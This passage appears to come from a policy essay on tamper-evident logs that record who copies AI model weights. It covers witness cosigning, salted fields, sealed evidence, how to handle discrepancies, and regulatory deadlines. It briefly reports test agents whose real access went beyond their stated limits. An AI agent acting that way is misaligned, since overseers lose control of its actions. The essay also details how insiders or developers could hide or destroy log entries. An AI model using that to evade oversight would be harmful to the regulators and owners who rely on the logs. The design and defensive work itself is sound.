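3. If he controlled the log's host or signing key, rely on entries that outside witnesses had cosigned before he gained control, and on copies he couldn't reach.
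4. If he controlled the capture points or the rules on what to log, look for independent records as well, because the log may be incomplete.

The case of the twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter shows why the timing matters. A company that hosted data for US government agencies fired them both in a video meeting on 18 February 2025. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that the company cut off Sohaib's access during the meeting but not Muneeb's, and that Muneeb deleted databases and destroyed logs over the next 56 minutes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* says the brothers deleted about 96 databases over several hours. A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy and other charges in May 2026.

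Muneeb was an outsider in the sense that he no longer worked for the company, so an investigator might have started by looking for a break-in. But he still had a working account and an insider's powers. Because he could destroy logs, the company's own records were unreliable.

Habryka's dispute with Anthropic suggests one way to misuse the rule. If a developer excludes people with access from its security promises, classifying more people by their access widens that exclusion. The rule should determine which evidence to trust without changing the developer's duty to protect the weights.

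A more serious objection is that investigators often don't know what powers a suspect had. On paper, OpenAI's agents could use only their test environments and a few approved services. After a security alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to a test but decided the test could continue. The extent of the agents' access became clear only in the investigation that followed another alert on 19 July. An administrator like Sharp might also alter the list of who has which permissions. Investigators can usually find out much more easily who worked for the company.

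The developer can meet part of this objection by logging every grant and removal of access and having witnesses cosign those entries too. This gives investigators a fixed record of the powers the developer granted, but not of any that someone took without authorization. They therefore have to start with the widest powers the suspect could plausibly have had and narrow them down as independent records allow. Until they finish, an honest administrator remains under suspicion for things he could have done but didn't.

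## What an entry contains and who may read it

A log can help an investigator only if its entries record the right facts. The developer's own reviewer, its partners and a regulator all depend on those facts, but most of them should not see everything. The developer can decide who may read each field.

### One entry, field by field

Half an hour after the log reached 7,300,000 entries, an engineer at the imagined developer starts copying its best model to a second data centre. A partner runs that data centre and will use the copy to answer users' questions. The log records the copy as entry 7,300,420. In the table, "reviewer" means the developer's internal reviewer.

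| Field | In this entry | Suspect it helps expose | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log number | 7,300,420 | Intruder, developer | Witness, reviewer, partner, regulator |
| Machine and its own entry number | Broker 3, number 88,214 | Intruder | Reviewer; regulator on request |
| Time on the machine's clock | 12:30:14 | All three | Reviewer, partner, regulator |
| Account | copy-runner | Intruder, insider | Reviewer |
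| Started by | Engineer 140, with signature | Insider | Reviewer; regulator on request |
| Approved by | Engineer 87, with signature | Insider | Reviewer; regulator on request |
| Purpose | Answer users from a second site | Insider, developer | Reviewer, regulator |
| Action | Copy | All three | Reviewer, partner, regulator |
| Weights | Model M, all files, with their hash | All three | Reviewer, partner, regulator |
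| Volume | 1.0 terabyte | Intruder, insider | Reviewer, partner, regulator |
| Source | Data centre 1, storage room B | Insider, developer | Reviewer, regulator |
| Destination | Data centre 2, partner P | Insider, developer | Reviewer, partner, regulator |
| Transfer receipt | Number 131, with both companies' signatures | Developer | Reviewer, partner, regulator |
| Declared copies afterwards | 13 | Developer | Reviewer, regulator |
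| Late entry or executive override | Neither | Developer | Reviewer, regulator |

The witness knows the log number only because each checkpoint includes the log's size. The partner may read six of the other fields. Because it received the copy, it already knows what they should contain and can check whether the developer recorded the transfer correctly. A regulator can usually judge custody without knowing which engineer carried out a transfer, so it has to ask for the staff numbers.

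### Fixing a field now and opening it later

The witnesses cosign the entry within a minute, long before anyone knows which fields a regulator will want. The developer therefore has to commit to every field without showing any of them. It can do so by hashing each field separately, together with a salt, which is a random number that it uses only once:

```
f1   = H(salt 1,  "machine", "broker 3, 88214")
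f2   = H(salt 2,  "time", "12:30:14")
...
f11  = H(salt 11, "destination", "data centre 2, partner P")
...
f14  = H(salt 14, "late or override", "neither")

leaf = H(f1, f2, ..., f14)
```

The log number needs no hash, because the leaf's position in the tree gives it. To open the destination for partner P, the developer sends the text of that field, salt 11, all 14 field hashes and an inclusion proof. The partner then does three things:

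1. It hashes the salt, the field's name and the text, and compares the result with f11.
2. It hashes the 14 field hashes together to get the leaf.
3. It checks with the inclusion proof that the leaf is in a cosigned checkpoint.

Revealing one field leaves the other 13 hidden. The developer cannot later claim that the same field said "partner Q", because nobody can find a second text and salt that produce the hash f11. This prevents the developer from changing the text, but the original text may still be false.

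*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) is an internet standard that uses this method for digital identity documents. Someone can prove a birth date to a shop, for example, without showing an address. The standard also includes each field's name in the hash. If a log entry's hashes left out the names, the developer could present the source of a copy as its destination. For the imagined developer, 14 hashes of 32 bytes and 14 salts of 16 bytes add 672 bytes to each entry, or about 5 gigabytes a year.

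The salts are necessary because many fields have few possible values. Suppose the developer left them out and recorded the engineer's surname. Partner P receives the hash of that field along with the others, and it can find the names of the developer's 3,000 employees on a networking site. It hashes one name after another (the hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters):

```
Hash in the entry:   71c4

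H("Adams")     =     e20b
H("Baptiste")  =     09f7
H("Chandra")   =     71c4     match
```

A laptop can hash all 3,000 names in well under a second. Staff numbers are no safer, because the partner can try every number. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* gives the example of an age between 18 and 100, which takes at most 83 guesses. Fett and colleagues recommend salts with 128 random bits. The partner would then have to try each name with about 3.4 × 10^38 possible salts.

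Every field of every entry needs a fresh salt. If Chandra's name were always hashed with the same salt, it would always produce the same hash, and the partner could tell that the same person had handled several of its transfers.

Each entry should also have all 14 fields, with "none" where a field doesn't apply. If only transfers to partners had a receipt field, a reader could recognize those transfers by counting the hashes in each entry. Fett and colleagues allow decoy hashes, which correspond to no field, to hide the true number of fields. *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (2025) points out that arranging the fields in a small hash tree has a similar weakness, because the length of a proof reveals roughly how many fields there are.

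### The argument for a single log

Because different readers can open different fields, the developer may not need a separate log for each suspect. The argument for using only one has three premises:

1. The same events matter whether the suspect is an intruder, an insider or the developer.
2. The developer can show each reader only the fields that this reader needs.
3. Witnesses can do their work without reading any fields.

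In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) make a similar case for recording how companies build and use language models. They argue that one record in a common format can support several kinds of oversight without separate logging for each. Their evidence is a small open-source library that records training, approvals and use. They have not yet studied how auditors work with the library, which has no outside witnesses.

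A single log would also make it harder for the developer to deceive anyone. If partner P and the regulator both open field 11 of entry 7,300,420, they must see the same destination.

### Events the company would not log for itself

Everyone who reads the log needs mostly the same events. For example, both the security team and the regulator would want to know about a bulk copy to an unfamiliar destination. But a regulator also needs some facts that a company worried only about thieves might never record.

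*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should tell regulators about the models they use internally, including roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access. This covers access to the weights of retired but still highly capable models. An employee who is allowed to copy the weights but never does creates no access event, which is another reason for the log to record permissions. A disk holding the weights creates no access event either while it sits untouched in a safe, so a regulator may want regular confirmation that it is still there.

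These additions are small. If the developer changes 2,000 permissions a year and confirms the location of its 13 copies every month, it adds 2,156 entries to the 7.3 million. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a shared core of fields that each sector can extend with a "profile" of further requirements. A regulator could write such a profile for the custody of weights, and should not leave this to the developer, which could omit events it would rather not report.

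Sharing the log may also make some entries less useful. If a regulator may read the purpose field, a cautious lawyer may advise engineers to write "operational need" every time, which satisfies the rule but gives the internal reviewer no useful information. Hicks mentions avoiding record-keeping as one way organisations escape blame. The developer could reduce the problem by making engineers choose from a list of specific purposes and by rejecting requests whose stated purpose doesn't fit their volume or destination.

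### A developer that refuses to open a field

Selective disclosure works well as cryptography, but it lets whoever holds the salts decide which facts to reveal. In Fett and colleagues' standard, an issuer such as a government signs the facts, and a separate holder, such as a citizen, chooses which to show. The developer has both roles here, so the secrecy meant to protect a citizen's privacy would let a developer suspected of misbehavior withhold facts from its regulator.

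If the regulator asks where a copy was sent and the developer replies that it has lost the salt, the regulator cannot confirm even a correct guess. The developer might also have filled the field with a meaningless number from the start, and nobody would notice until someone asked to open it.

One remedy is to treat every unopened field as a failed check, whatever reason is given. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, apply this rule to audits of private data, such as secret test questions for AI models. The owner first commits to salted hashes of all its items. A public randomness beacon, a network that publishes an unpredictable number every few seconds, then determines which items the owner must open, so neither the owner nor the auditor can steer the choice.

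The regulator could use the same method for log entries. If there are fifty entries that the developer cannot open honestly, a regulator that draws one entry in ten has a better than 99 percent chance of drawing at least one of them. If there is only one such entry, the chance is 10 percent. Karamuk and colleagues also show how an owner could cheat by committing to several versions of its data and presenting the one with the most favorable draw. If ten of 1,000 items are bad, trying five versions raises the owner's chance of escaping detection from 35 to 88 percent. In a witnessed log, honest witnesses would prevent this by cosigning only one version. But sampling cannot reveal access that the developer never logged.

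A stronger remedy is to take away the developer's power to refuse. A regulator could require the developer to deposit an encrypted copy of every entry with a third party, and that copy should include the salts. The regulator would open a random sample now and then to check that the deposit matches the log. It could also investigate an entry without telling the developer which one. Because a complete deposit would be valuable to thieves, two officials should each hold half of the decryption key.

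The developer might offer to use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about a field without revealing the field's contents. For example, the developer could show that no destination was in a barred country. Hicks warns that such proofs can limit auditors to checking statements chosen by someone else. A regulator that asks only about barred countries would not learn that half the copies went to one small, unfamiliar company.

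### What readers could give away

Even an authorized reader may misuse the information in a field or lose control of it. The internal reviewer learns who can copy the weights and which approvers ask few questions. If she is dishonest, or talks to someone who is, this information helps an insider plan a theft. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report on insider threats in a separate, confidential annex, because details of access rules, monitoring and staff vetting could guide a thief. They note that companies rarely publish the results of security tests for the same reason.

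Outside readers bring their own computers and passwords, which creates security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine these risks for independent evaluators. Their report, from the British think tank RUSI, had Google's support and drew on 39 experts. Its risk ratings are largely expert judgment. The report leaves out regulators, but three of the risks it covers apply to them too: stolen credentials, access that continues after the work is over, and accidental exposure.

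Both accidents and theft have happened before. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In 2025 attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used the tokens to copy large amounts of data.

A regulator that opened the destinations of all 18,250 bulk copies in a year would have a record of where the weights are. It should open only the destinations it needs to answer a question and keep no permanent collection of the results. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, recorded sessions, and secure environments from which a reader cannot export data. A regulator could examine the most sensitive fields in such an environment, as long as it controls its own notes and the developer cannot end the session.

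### What a witness can infer from counts and timing

The third premise is sound because witnesses can verify that the log only grows without reading the fields in its entries. But each checkpoint of the log includes its size, so witnesses can still see how many entries have been added, and a witness may be a competitor of the company that keeps the log.

On an ordinary day, the imagined developer adds about 14 entries a minute. If these events are independent, the number will usually stay within seven or eight of that average. If the developer loads a new model onto 3,000 servers in an hour, two days before releasing it, the servers add 50 entries a minute, and the witness sees 64 instead of 14. After two or three releases, the witness could predict the next one. A training run that saves its progress on many machines at once would cause regular spikes, which would stop when the training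 ended. A single bulk copy adds only one entry and would not stand out.

Partners can also use entry numbers to work out how active the developer is. If P's transfers are entries 7,300,420 and 7,900,420, P knows that the developer made about 600,000 entries in between. Hicks reports that people can search Certificate Transparency logs, whose entries anyone can read, for business relationships and unreleased products. The salts in the weight-access log hide that kind of detail but not the pace of activity.

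The developer could fill quiet minutes with dummy entries, but to hide a minute with 400 entries it would need 400 in every minute, or 576,000 a day instead of 20,000. The reviewer would also need to be able to open every dummy, or the developer could hide prepared excuses among them.

Grouping the entries by minute adds less overhead. The developer builds a small hash tree from each minute's entries and puts only its root, with a salted count, into the log that the witnesses see. That log grows by one leaf a minute, however busy the developer is. The entries are as well protected as before, because changing one would change the root for its minute. After a year, an inclusion proof for an entry from an ordinary minute needs up to four hashes to connect the entry to its minute's root and about 20 to connect that root to the log, compared with 23 in total in the original design. A partner could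 still infer from a long proof that the minute was busy, so the developer could pad the small trees to a fixed size.

With this arrangement, no witness could warn that the rate of log entries had jumped from 14 a minute to 400. The internal reviewer, who can open the counts, would have to watch for such jumps.

### One log or several linked logs

The developer could instead keep a security log for its own staff and a much smaller custody log for the regulator, and link them by hash:

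```
Custody log, entry 131:   model M copied from data centre 1 to partner P
                          declared copies now 13
                          see security log, leaf hash of entry 7,300,420
```

Ojewale and colleagues propose such links, which they call signed pointers, for companies that cannot share their full logs. The regulator can ask for an inclusion proof to confirm that the security log contains the matching entry without opening any of its fields.

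| | One shared log | Separate logs with links |
|---|---|---|
| Different accounts for different readers | Impossible for a field that both readers open | Possible until somebody compares the logs |
| A reader's access falls into the wrong hands | The thief gets that reader's fields and perhaps the pace of activity | The thief gets the contents of one log |
| Rules on events and storage | One set has to satisfy everybody | Each log can have its own |
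| Running costs | One group of witnesses | Several groups, and somebody to match the logs |

Separate logs protect confidential information better. If a regulator's employee leaked the whole custody log, it would reveal a few hundred transfers but nothing about the engineers or the other 7.3 million events.

The main weakness is that the links run only from custody entries to the security log. The regulator can follow every custody entry to the security log, but it cannot see a transfer that has no custody entry. To find one, somebody has to check all 18,250 bulk copies in the security log and work out which should have a custody entry. Honest mistakes would make this harder, because if the software failed to pass on one transfer in a hundred, it would produce a few innocent mismatches a year.

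Several logs written by the same developer add no independent evidence. Links between logs are more valuable when the logs belong to different organisations. If partner P records the copy in its own log and each company's entry contains the other's hash, neither can later deny the transfer.

For access events, the imagined developer should therefore keep one log, with salted fields and entries grouped by minute, and deposit the salts outside the company. If a regulator suspects the developer, it gains more from seeing the same entries as everyone else than from a tidier log made only for it. Partners should keep their own logs and link them to the developer's.

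The record of who has read the log should be separate from the log itself. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging each export of evidence as an event. But if those events went into the main log, an insider with permission to read it could discover that somebody had just opened forty entries about her.

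## What to do when records disagree

Partner P and the regulator compare their checkpoints for a log of 7,400,000 entries. Both carry the developer's valid signature, but their roots differ. The conflict proves that one key signed two versions of the log, but not who used the key. The developer may be keeping a second version to hide a transfer, a thief may have copied the key, or a faulty program may have signed a test log with it. An honest developer needs to hear about the conflict within minutes so that it can stop a theft, but a dishonest one would use the same warning to destroy evidence.

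### Who used the signing key?

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that a thief who has a log's signing key can show false logs to chosen victims without the log's real operator knowing. Their remedy is CoSi, a protocol that collected cosignatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds in their tests. If the victims accept only cosigned statements, the thief must either steal the witnesses' keys too or show the false version to an honest witness. That witness may not be able to tell which of two conflicting statements is genuine, but it can make sure people learn of the conflict.

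Suppose a thief with the imagined developer's signing key adds one false entry to a copy of the log and sends the new checkpoint to all three witnesses. The signature and the consistency proof are valid, so the witnesses cosign it. A minute later they refuse the developer's own checkpoint because the old size submitted with it doesn't match their records. A crashed server can also cause a size mismatch. But if the witnesses have recorded a larger size than that of the log on the developer's disks, either somebody else has used the key or the developer has lost entries and restored an old backup.

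A signing module that counts its signatures can help identify the source of the conflict. If it made no extra signature, someone has copied the key. If it did, the request came from inside the developer's systems. That count is enough for the developer's security team, but a regulator has less reason to trust a count the developer reports, and a guilty developer can claim that a thief had its key. The regulator can ask how partner P got its checkpoint. If P downloaded matching checkpoints from the developer's official server for months, a thief would have had to control that server or P's connection to it all that time. The regulator should also give less weight to a report of key theft made only after the conflict is discovered.

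DigiCert, a certificate authority unrelated to DigiNotar, faced this kind of doubt in May 2020. Attackers had exploited flaws in Salt, a program for managing servers, and might have reached the signing key of one of DigiCert's Certificate Transparency logs. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) says the company stopped adding entries to the log and did not believe anyone had misused the key. Google retired the log anyway. O'Brien explains in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (2020) that the Chrome team treats nearly every log failure as intentional because it cannot distinguish accidental from intentional misbehavior.

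Google could safely adopt this rule because every certificate that relied on the log also had a promise from another log in good standing. The imagined developer can adopt the same rule for its own log, because it can retire a log without accusing anyone. Whatever the cause of the conflict, the developer closes the log, replaces the key and starts a new log whose first entry contains the last undisputed checkpoint. A regulator can't use the rule to decide penalties, because that would break the principle that no innocent party gets named, which is central to Treitz and Künnemann's account of blame.

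Chrome's cut-off for the log fell about 24 hours after the attack. Someone on the mailing list asked whether Google had evidence that the key had been safe until then. O'Brien replied that the date was meant only to keep existing certificates working. A developer should record separately when it closed a log and when it may have lost control of the key, or a later investigator could mistake one for the other.

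### One wrong bit in 65 million entries

In 2021 DigiCert lost another log, Yeti 2022, without any attack. On 30 June a monitoring program run by the engineer Andrew Ayer downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root that differed from the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, describes how he found the cause. He traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, computed its correct hash, and tried flipping each bit until the result matched a hash in DigiCert's tree. The last bit of the first byte was wrong:

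```
Correct hash, first byte:     10110111
Hash in DigiCert's tree:      10110110
```

In his message to the other log engineers, Ayer called a hardware error, from a cosmic ray or something similar, the most likely explanation. The one-bit difference supports him, because changing a single character of an entry changes about 128 of its hash's 256 bits, and nobody could find a text whose hash differs in just one. A developer also couldn't disown an embarrassing entry by flipping a bit on purpose, because an investigator could flip it back and show which text the hash came from.

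Witnesses would not have noticed the error. DigiCert's tree contained the wrong hash before the company signed the checkpoint, so every later root was computed from it and the consistency proofs would have succeeded. Only someone who computes the root from the entries can find such a fault. For the imagined developer, the reviewer or whoever holds the deposited copy should do this, which takes a minute or two for a year's entries.

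DigiCert could not repair the log because it had already signed the root and would have had to invent an entry that produced the wrong hash. If a developer in this position corrected the hash and rebuilt the tree, the next consistency proof would fail and the accident would look like tampering.

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. He attributes two to cosmic rays, one to a security compromise, and twelve to unsuitable storage or to software that accepted certificates faster than it could add them to the tree. Four have no known cause, though he suspects the same software design. He lists no failure as deliberate. Even signed contradictions had ordinary causes. In 2016 an operator reused a log's key for a test log, in 2017 somebody botched a database recovery, and in 2020 an operator connected a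 test log to production data.

A regulator that had treated each of these failures as a lie would have been wrong nearly every time. But the figures are weaker evidence that an AI developer is innocent. A developer suspected of a forbidden transfer may have much more to gain by hiding an entry than the operator of a certificate log usually does, and Ayer could count only the failures that somebody noticed. He also estimates that better software would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. It would store each checkpoint before promising anything, and it would detect a reused key or a second program writing to the log. If a developer has installed such software, an accident is a less plausible explanation for a failure.

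### Entries that go missing by accident

An entry can also vanish before it reaches the hash tree. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a log of AI agents' actions in which several programs write to one file. The log lost 9.66 percent of its records with two programs writing at once, 21.93 percent with four, and 31.32 percent with eight. Some lines were only partly written, and the software that read the file skipped damaged lines without a warning. A lock that let only one program write at a time eliminated the loss, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Writes from the imagined developer's five broker machines would probably collide less often at 20,000 events a day, but the machines need the same lock.

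The certificate authority Certainly (2026) found a similar gap in its own records. During a capacity test in April 2026, it issued 280 to 360 certificates a second, which overloaded the channel that carried its audit entries and left 5,868 certificates without some or all of their entries. The authority noticed the gap only during its annual audit, after all of these certificates had expired. The test program had generated all but one, which belonged to an ordinary customer.

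An overload drops entries regardless of whose they are, so investigators should look at which entries are missing. Suppose the developer says that an overload lost one entry in ten at random. If partner P holds five receipts from that period and all five matching entries are missing, the chance of that under the developer's account is 1 in 100,000. If the missing entries are spread evenly over partners, machines and engineers, the account is plausible. A single missing entry can't show a pattern, so investigators need other evidence.

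Sometimes an entry still exists but the operator cannot produce it. In April 2026 a Certificate Transparency log run by Sectigo returned errors whenever anyone asked for certain entries. Stradling (2026) reports in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair* that a damaged database index caused the errors. Rebuilding the index took almost 23 hours, and less than two weeks later the new one was also damaged. The errors stopped after Sectigo moved the log to another host machine. A developer that blames a similar fault for a missing entry may be telling the truth, and the regulator can check later, because the recovered text has to match the cosigned root.

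Databases can misdate entries too. Gable (2022) reports that after a database migration, a few entries in the *Oak 2022* log appeared with times days or weeks later than their neighbours'. In the imagined developer's log, the time is one of the hashed fields, so if the original time reproduces the leaf hash and the displayed time doesn't, the error is in the database and nobody has altered the log.

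Some gaps in the log are lawful. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that could track the Commission's own access to a model, as far as an evaluation requires this. A cloud provider might then have a record of someone reading the weights when the log has none. A dishonest developer could also use such an evaluation to explain away a hidden copy. The Commission should therefore keep its own record of when it had access, so it can check such explanations.

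### Five discrepancies and the next test for each

| Discrepancy | Innocent explanations | Other explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consistency proof fails | A restored backup, a software fault | An intruder, an administrator or the developer changed old entries | Compare the deposited entries with the current ones and see which changed |
| Two signed checkpoints of one size have different roots | A test log with the real key, a botched recovery | A stolen key, a split view | See which version has cosignatures, how each reader got its copy, and which entries differ |
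| Heartbeats stop | A crash, a network fault, planned maintenance | An intruder or administrator switched off logging | Check the firewall's records for data that the machine sent during the gap |
| An independent record has no matching entry | An overload, a clerical error, a regulator's unlogged access | The developer left the event out, or somebody took the weights by another route | Look for a jump in the sending machine's own entry numbers |
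| An entry has no approval | An emergency, a late signature | An insider or intruder got around the rule, or an executive overrode it | Ask the approver through a separate channel and check whether the broker released the key |

Restoring a backup and deleting an embarrassing entry can both make a consistency proof fail. An honest restoration loses all the newest entries, whatever they were about. If the log lacks a single entry but still has later ones, a restoration doesn't explain the gap. Checking which entries are missing requires a copy that the suspect doesn't control.

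If heartbeats wait in a queue, they can keep arriving after a machine has failed or an intruder has taken it over. Something similar may have happened in September 2022, when DigiCert reported a database failure in its Yeti logs but the logs still seemed to be issuing new checkpoints. In the discussion *Yeti CT log database issue* (2022), Kurt Roeckx suggested that DigiCert was publishing each checkpoint 12 hours after creating it. When heartbeats stop, investigators should therefore use the time at which the machine created the last one, and compare it with the witnesses' timestamps.

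The entry numbers help most when a partner has a receipt but the log has no entry. Suppose broker 3 was supposed to release the key for a transfer at 14:02. If its own numbers skip at that time, it created an entry that later got lost or that somebody removed. If the numbers continue without a gap, the broker probably never created one, and an overload on the way to the log doesn't explain the missing entry. The weights may have left by a route that bypasses the broker, or someone who controls it may have suppressed the entry and adjusted the numbers.

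An entry without an approval may simply record a request that the broker rejected. If the broker did release the key, the reviewer should telephone the approver. She may have agreed orally during an outage, or she may not have known about the request.

If these tests give no clear result, the developer should record the discrepancy as unexplained and keep the evidence. A second unexplained discrepancy that benefits the same person would make the first more suspicious.

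### Responding to an intruder, an insider or the developer

If the tests point to an intruder, the developer first has to contain the intrusion by pausing bulk copies, disconnecting the log's host from the network, and replacing the signing key and any credentials the intruder could have reached. It should copy the host's memory and disk before shutting it down, since a hurried shutdown can itself leave a log that fails its signature check, as may have happened at DigiNotar.

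The developer then returns to the last checkpoint that the witnesses cosigned before the earliest sign of the break-in. It keeps the later entries but treats them as unconfirmed. If the intruder arrived at 3 a.m. and staff noticed at noon, about 7,500 entries are in doubt. Only about 19 of these are bulk copies, so a reviewer can compare them by hand with the firewall's records and partners' receipts that afternoon, and software can check the rest.

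When the suspect is an insider, the developer should save the records before it does anything she could notice. It should then suspend her access to the weights and close all her accounts at the same moment. Muneeb Akhter destroyed logs through an account his employer had left open while firing him. Suspension is better than dismissal because an intruder may have used her password and she may be the best witness. If the evidence is weak, the key broker could require everyone to get an additional approval for a few days, which restrains her without singling her out.

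The inquiry should be discreet, both for her sake and because gossip may alert accomplices. Only the investigator, a lawyer and one senior manager outside her chain of command need to know her name. The investigator should examine everything she has done with the weights, which Google did not do when it first questioned Linwei Ding. Before anyone decides on a penalty, she should see the entries about her and have a chance to explain them.

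A developer under suspicion can't run the inquiry. A regulator or court orders it to preserve its records, with a penalty for destroying any, and sends similar orders to its cloud providers and partners. The witnesses also need an order, because the witness protocol requires each to store only the latest checkpoint it verified. Older checkpoints could disappear within a minute unless someone else has kept them.

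Inspectors then copy the log entries, salts, key broker records and network data, and question staff without executives in the room. The developer can respond to the inspectors' provisional findings, but someone else publishes the conclusion. Even if nobody finds a hidden copy of the weights, the conclusion may be that the developer refused access, as North Korea did. Claiming to have lost the salts, for example, would count as refusing access.

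### Who should hear first

If an intruder or an insider is responsible, the developer should be told first, because nobody else can revoke passwords, stop a transfer or disconnect a machine, and a theft can be over in 13 minutes. But if the developer is the culprit, telling it first gives it time to delete salts, move the hidden copy, agree on a story with the partner and add a late entry with a prepared excuse.

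The order of notification can depend on what the developer already knows, but it shouldn't depend on who is responsible, because whoever finds the discrepancy usually doesn't know that. When a witness refuses a checkpoint, the refusal goes to the developer's server, so calling the security team as well gives a dishonest developer little new information. But the developer may not know that partner P has shown its receipts to the regulator. If someone called about a missing transfer, a guilty developer would learn which records to worry about.

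The following order would work in both situations:

1. The finder saves the signed checkpoints, proofs, receipts and times, and a program sends an encrypted copy to a holder outside the developer. The regulator can open this copy if the discrepancy remains unexplained after, say, 24 hours.
2. At the same moment, the developer's security team gets a short warning through a channel that does not pass through the log's host. The warning asks the team to pause bulk copies and check for a break-in, without listing the evidence.
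3. Within the hour, the outside holder asks the witnesses, cloud providers and partners to preserve their records of the period.
4. The security team then receives the details it needs to run the next test. If the tests point to an executive or to the company as a whole, the details go to the regulator instead, and to an independent board member if he or she is not implicated.
5. An employee under suspicion hears about it once the investigator has saved the records and suspended her access.
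6. The public hears when somebody has reached a conclusion, or earlier if people need to protect themselves.

Steps 1 and 2 have to be automatic, because otherwise a reviewer employed by the developer would have to decide, under pressure, whether to send evidence about her employer to an outsider. Automation also makes the report routine, so sending it is not an accusation. Most of the sealed copies would concern crashes and restored backups, and nobody would ever open them.

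One objection is that the short warning withholds information from an honest developer while a theft is under way. A thief can copy the complete model four times in an hour. The pause in bulk copies is meant to address this risk, but it will not stop a thief who can bypass the key broker. If the evidence suggests that copying is continuing, the finder should give the developer the details at once, even though this may warn a culprit.

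Even a short warning also alerts a guilty developer. The developer still can't change entries that witnesses have cosigned, and if it destroys salts or text within an hour of the warning, the timing will count against it. The regulator loses more if the developer moves a hidden copy of the weights during that hour, so the requests to cloud providers should follow quickly.

### Deadlines, powers and penalties

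In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI also promise to report serious incidents to authorities by set deadlines. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, summarizes the timetable as an initial report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is over. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the two-day limit covers serious disruption of critical infrastructure, while the 15-day limit covers serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, the limit is five days.

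The deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, and a developer could interpret "aware" in its own favor. If a witness refused a checkpoint on Monday and the developer says it discovered the theft on Friday, the witness's record shows that the developer had reason to look on Monday. According to the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. That risk of loss is a good reason to seal the evidence automatically.

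According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

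The Commission's implementing regulation works fairly well when the developer is the suspect. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts them, at every level available to the developer's own employees. It can appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they had with the developer in the previous 12 months. In urgent cases it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The developer can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings, so it can't adapt its story to the evidence early on. It then has at least 21 days to respond. But the access is for evaluating a model, so it helps less in finding a disk that the developer never declared.

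California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives a large developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft of weights counts only if someone is killed or injured, so most custody disputes would not trigger either deadline. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which was due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

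Such fines may not deter a profitable lie. If a forbidden transfer earns $50 million and the developer expects an even chance of getting caught, a fine of $1 million lowers its expected gain by 1 percent. Losing customers or government contracts would probably worry the developer more.

A developer that sells to the US government is also subject to the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against fraudulent contractors. In October 2021 LOGZONE, which provides logistics to the Navy, gave its own cybersecurity the top score of 110 on a scale that goes down to −203, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026). Government assessors scored it at −170 in February 2024. The company settled in June 2026 without any determination of liability, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The case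 concerned a lack of safeguards that could have exposed defense information, but the department did not allege that anyone had stolen it.

An outside assessment exposed LOGZONE's score more than two years after the company reported it. In a larger case, the aerospace company ILC agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million over similar allegations, without admitting liability. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, reports that the whistleblower was the company's former director of cybersecurity, who will receive $2.35 million of the settlement. If an AI developer had promised the government in a contract to keep its weights secure, a head of security ordered by an executive to leave a transfer out of the log could have a similar claim.
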